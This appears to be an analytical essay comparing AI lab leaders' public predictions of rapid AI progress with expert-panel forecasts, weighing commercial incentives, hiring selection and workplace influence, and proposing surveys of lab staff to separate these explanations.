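| Lab leader's statement | Closest forecast from LEAP's experts |
|---|---|
| Amodei, January 2025: by 2026 or 2027, AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" | On average, they expect 23% of the panel to judge progress by the end of 2030 as "rapid" |
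| Amodei, May 2025: AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% in one to five years | The median expert expects 2% more white-collar jobs by the end of 2030, against 6.8% on the recent trend |
| Musk, August 2025: agreed that AI and robots will replace all jobs by 2030 | The same forecast of 2% |

Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that the statements and the forecasts aren't directly comparable. For example, unemployment depends on more than white-collar jobs, and "could" is not a probability. A later comparison by the Forecasting Research Institute has the same problem. It mentions Altman's prediction of ten-person companies worth a billion dollars "pretty soon", but LEAP's question required three companies, each with five employees and a value of $10 billion. Someone could agree with Altman and still give the median expert's date of 2032.

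Even so, the gap between forecasts of 2% job growth and forecasts that all jobs will be replaced is too large for wording to explain. Executives may exaggerate, since they raise money on their forecasts and face no penalty for bad ones. LEAP rewards accuracy, and it finds that industry experts and computer scientists make similar forecasts. If so, paying people to be accurate removes most of the exaggeration.

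But the panel would produce the same results if executives were sincere and their staff agreed with them. Few of the industry experts are lab staff, so lab staff could share Amodei's expectations without moving the industry median far. Executives could also be sincere but unusual even within their own companies, since a person who starts a company to build AGI probably expected it sooner than most of the people who later took jobs there. Private forecasts from lab staff on the same questions would distinguish between these explanations. Field has proposed that a US government agency run regular anonymised interviews with lab researchers, to learn what they expect "separate from what their companies say in public".

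The leaders don't all agree. Murphy and colleagues summarise their predictions as human-level or superhuman AI by 2026–2029, but one leader they quote, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, said in August 2025 that AGI might arrive in five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, his lab belongs to Google and doesn't have to persuade outside investors to fund it. That fits the commercial explanation, but there are too few leaders to establish a pattern, and Hassabis may mean something more demanding by AGI.

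Exaggeration by executives could also widen the gap if academics have learned to discount whatever companies announce, because they would then be too sceptical of claims that are true. On LEAP's question about the Millennium Prize Problems, forecasters who gave high estimates most often cited a statement by Google DeepMind's chief executive that his team was close to solving one. Those who gave low estimates mostly didn't mention it, and some dismissed it as a corporate pronouncement.

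### Incentives that push the other way

Companies don't always gain from calling their systems powerful. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 argued that its Claude Opus 4.6 model posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research, so the convenient answer was that the model couldn't do a researcher's job. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, that conclusion rested mainly on a survey that asked 16 staff whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

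METR (2026) judged the survey weak evidence because of its size, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no", and with 16 people each answer shifts the result by about six percentage points. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based that judgment on other evidence, including its own tests. Staff who play down their current model for a safety report and play up the next one for investors would look cautious on near-term questions and bold on long-term ones. Early access to models should produce the opposite pattern.

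Lab staff may also overrate AI's help without meaning to. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* reports that Anthropic employees put the speed-up in their coding at 1.25 times, and seven months later at 4 times, and describes both figures as probably too high. A constant proportional bias would not change how fast the gain over working without AI grew. If staff always report twice the true gain, the real speed-ups were 1.125 and 2.5 times, and the gain still grew twelvefold, from 0.125 to 1.5, as it did in the reported figures (0.25 to 3). Workplace enthusiasm distorts a forecast based on that trend only if the enthusiasm is growing, which is possible at a company whose revenue is growing and whose models are improving quickly.

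The most obvious pressure on academics is towards caution, since a reviewer can reject a paper for claiming too much. But academics who publish on self-improving AI have more to gain if the field expects it to happen soon. The stigma around the subject also seems to be weakening, since ICLR hosted a workshop on it in 2026. If stigma was leading academics to forecast later dates, their forecasts should now move earlier even on questions where the evidence hasn't changed. A survey could test the effect of stigma directly by randomly assigning half of its academics to answer under their own names and the other half to answer anonymously. Doing the same with lab staff would measure the commercial pressure on them.

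LEAP's prizes for accuracy only partly guard against either pressure, because the scoring rule barely penalizes small misstatements. Reporting something other than your true belief raises your expected Brier penalty by the square of the difference. A professor who believes 40% and reports 30% therefore adds 0.1², or 0.01, to her expected penalty, while answering 50% to every question gives a penalty of 0.25. But a panelist has little to gain from a small misstatement, since LEAP publishes its results by group.

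### Belief without a product to sell

If commercial incentives were the main reason for early forecasts, people without a commercial stake should give later ones. Jurkovic, then an intern at METR, informally polled its staff. More than half gave a median date before the end of 2030 for AGI, defined as AI able to automate 95% of the fully remote jobs that existed in 2023. Jurkovic guessed that the true share was about 80%, but said that the method "wasn't super robust". Jurkovic's post gives no date for the poll.

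METR sells no AI models, so people can expect AGI soon without commercial pressure. But the poll can't separate self-selection from workplace influence. People who expect dangerous AI within a few years are more likely to apply to METR, and once there they regularly see AI time horizons rise. Donors may also be more willing to fund an evaluator if they think AGI is near.

*Pacing the Frontier*, a public statement by lab staff, warns that companies "could be close to automating AI research" and asks the US government to support tools for deliberately slowing it. This is some evidence against the idea that lab staff only promote their employers' products. A copy of the signatory list posted by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) shows 1,134 people on 28 July 2026, of whom 267 signed anonymously and so gained no public credit. But Field notes that Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement,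 so signing it didn't mean defying an employer, and warning that a technology is dangerously powerful can also advertise it. The statement gives no date for automation, and staff who thought it was decades away had little reason to sign.

Nearly half of the signatories (533) worked at Anthropic, compared with 191 at Google, a far larger company. Both companies want to make money from AI, so the difference more likely comes from whom they hire, how staff talk at work or how the statement circulated.

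National differences also suggest that financial incentives don't fully explain the remaining disagreement. A professor from China told Field and colleagues that Chinese AI companies are "very application oriented" and just want to make money, and that people on the social network Weibo think an intelligence explosion is years away. If he is right, commercial companies can also be sceptical of an intelligence explosion. But he is one person, and in AI Impacts' surveys, researchers educated in Asia gave earlier dates than those educated in North America.

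### People who join and people who leave

Former lab staff offer a partial test of selection against workplace influence. Researchers who joined because they already expected fast progress should still expect it after leaving, whereas some of those persuaded by their colleagues should drift back towards the academics' view. The former lab researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed were more divided about the path to automation than the current ones, which slightly favours workplace influence over selection.

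But only four of the participants were former staff, which is too few to settle it. Even if all seven current staff had seen a clear path and two of the four former staff had not, the difference could easily be luck. If the two doubters were spread at random among the eleven people, both would be former staff about 11% of the time (4/11 × 3/10). Three doubters, all former staff, would be more convincing, because that would happen by chance only about 2% of the time (4/11 × 3/10 × 2/9).

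The four are also not a random sample of lab staff. Some people may leave a lab because they stop believing in its plans, and others because they expect those plans to succeed and are frightened by that. Either kind of departure could make former staff look different from current staff even if working at a lab changes nobody's mind. Former employees may still own shares in the company, which would preserve their financial incentive. The study's participant list doesn't include when or why each of the four left.

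Looking at recruits would avoid some of these problems. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* already asks staff for their start date, team and years of experience. With one added question about automated AI research, Anthropic could compare new recruits with people who have been there for years. The survey also asks for names, and Anthropic would have to drop that question to learn what staff say in private. Any difference could still come from selection, because people who joined when the company was small and unproven probably had stronger beliefs than people who joined after it became famous. Asking the same people again each year would show whether their views change.

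LEAP's data could provide a rougher test sooner. Its team moved some people from its lists of computer science authors into the industry group because they now work at companies. It would be evidence of self-selection if they already expected faster progress than their university colleagues when they changed jobs, but their current forecasts can't show whether they did. The team could ask when each person moved, then check whether those who left university last year forecast like academics or like people who have spent a decade in industry.
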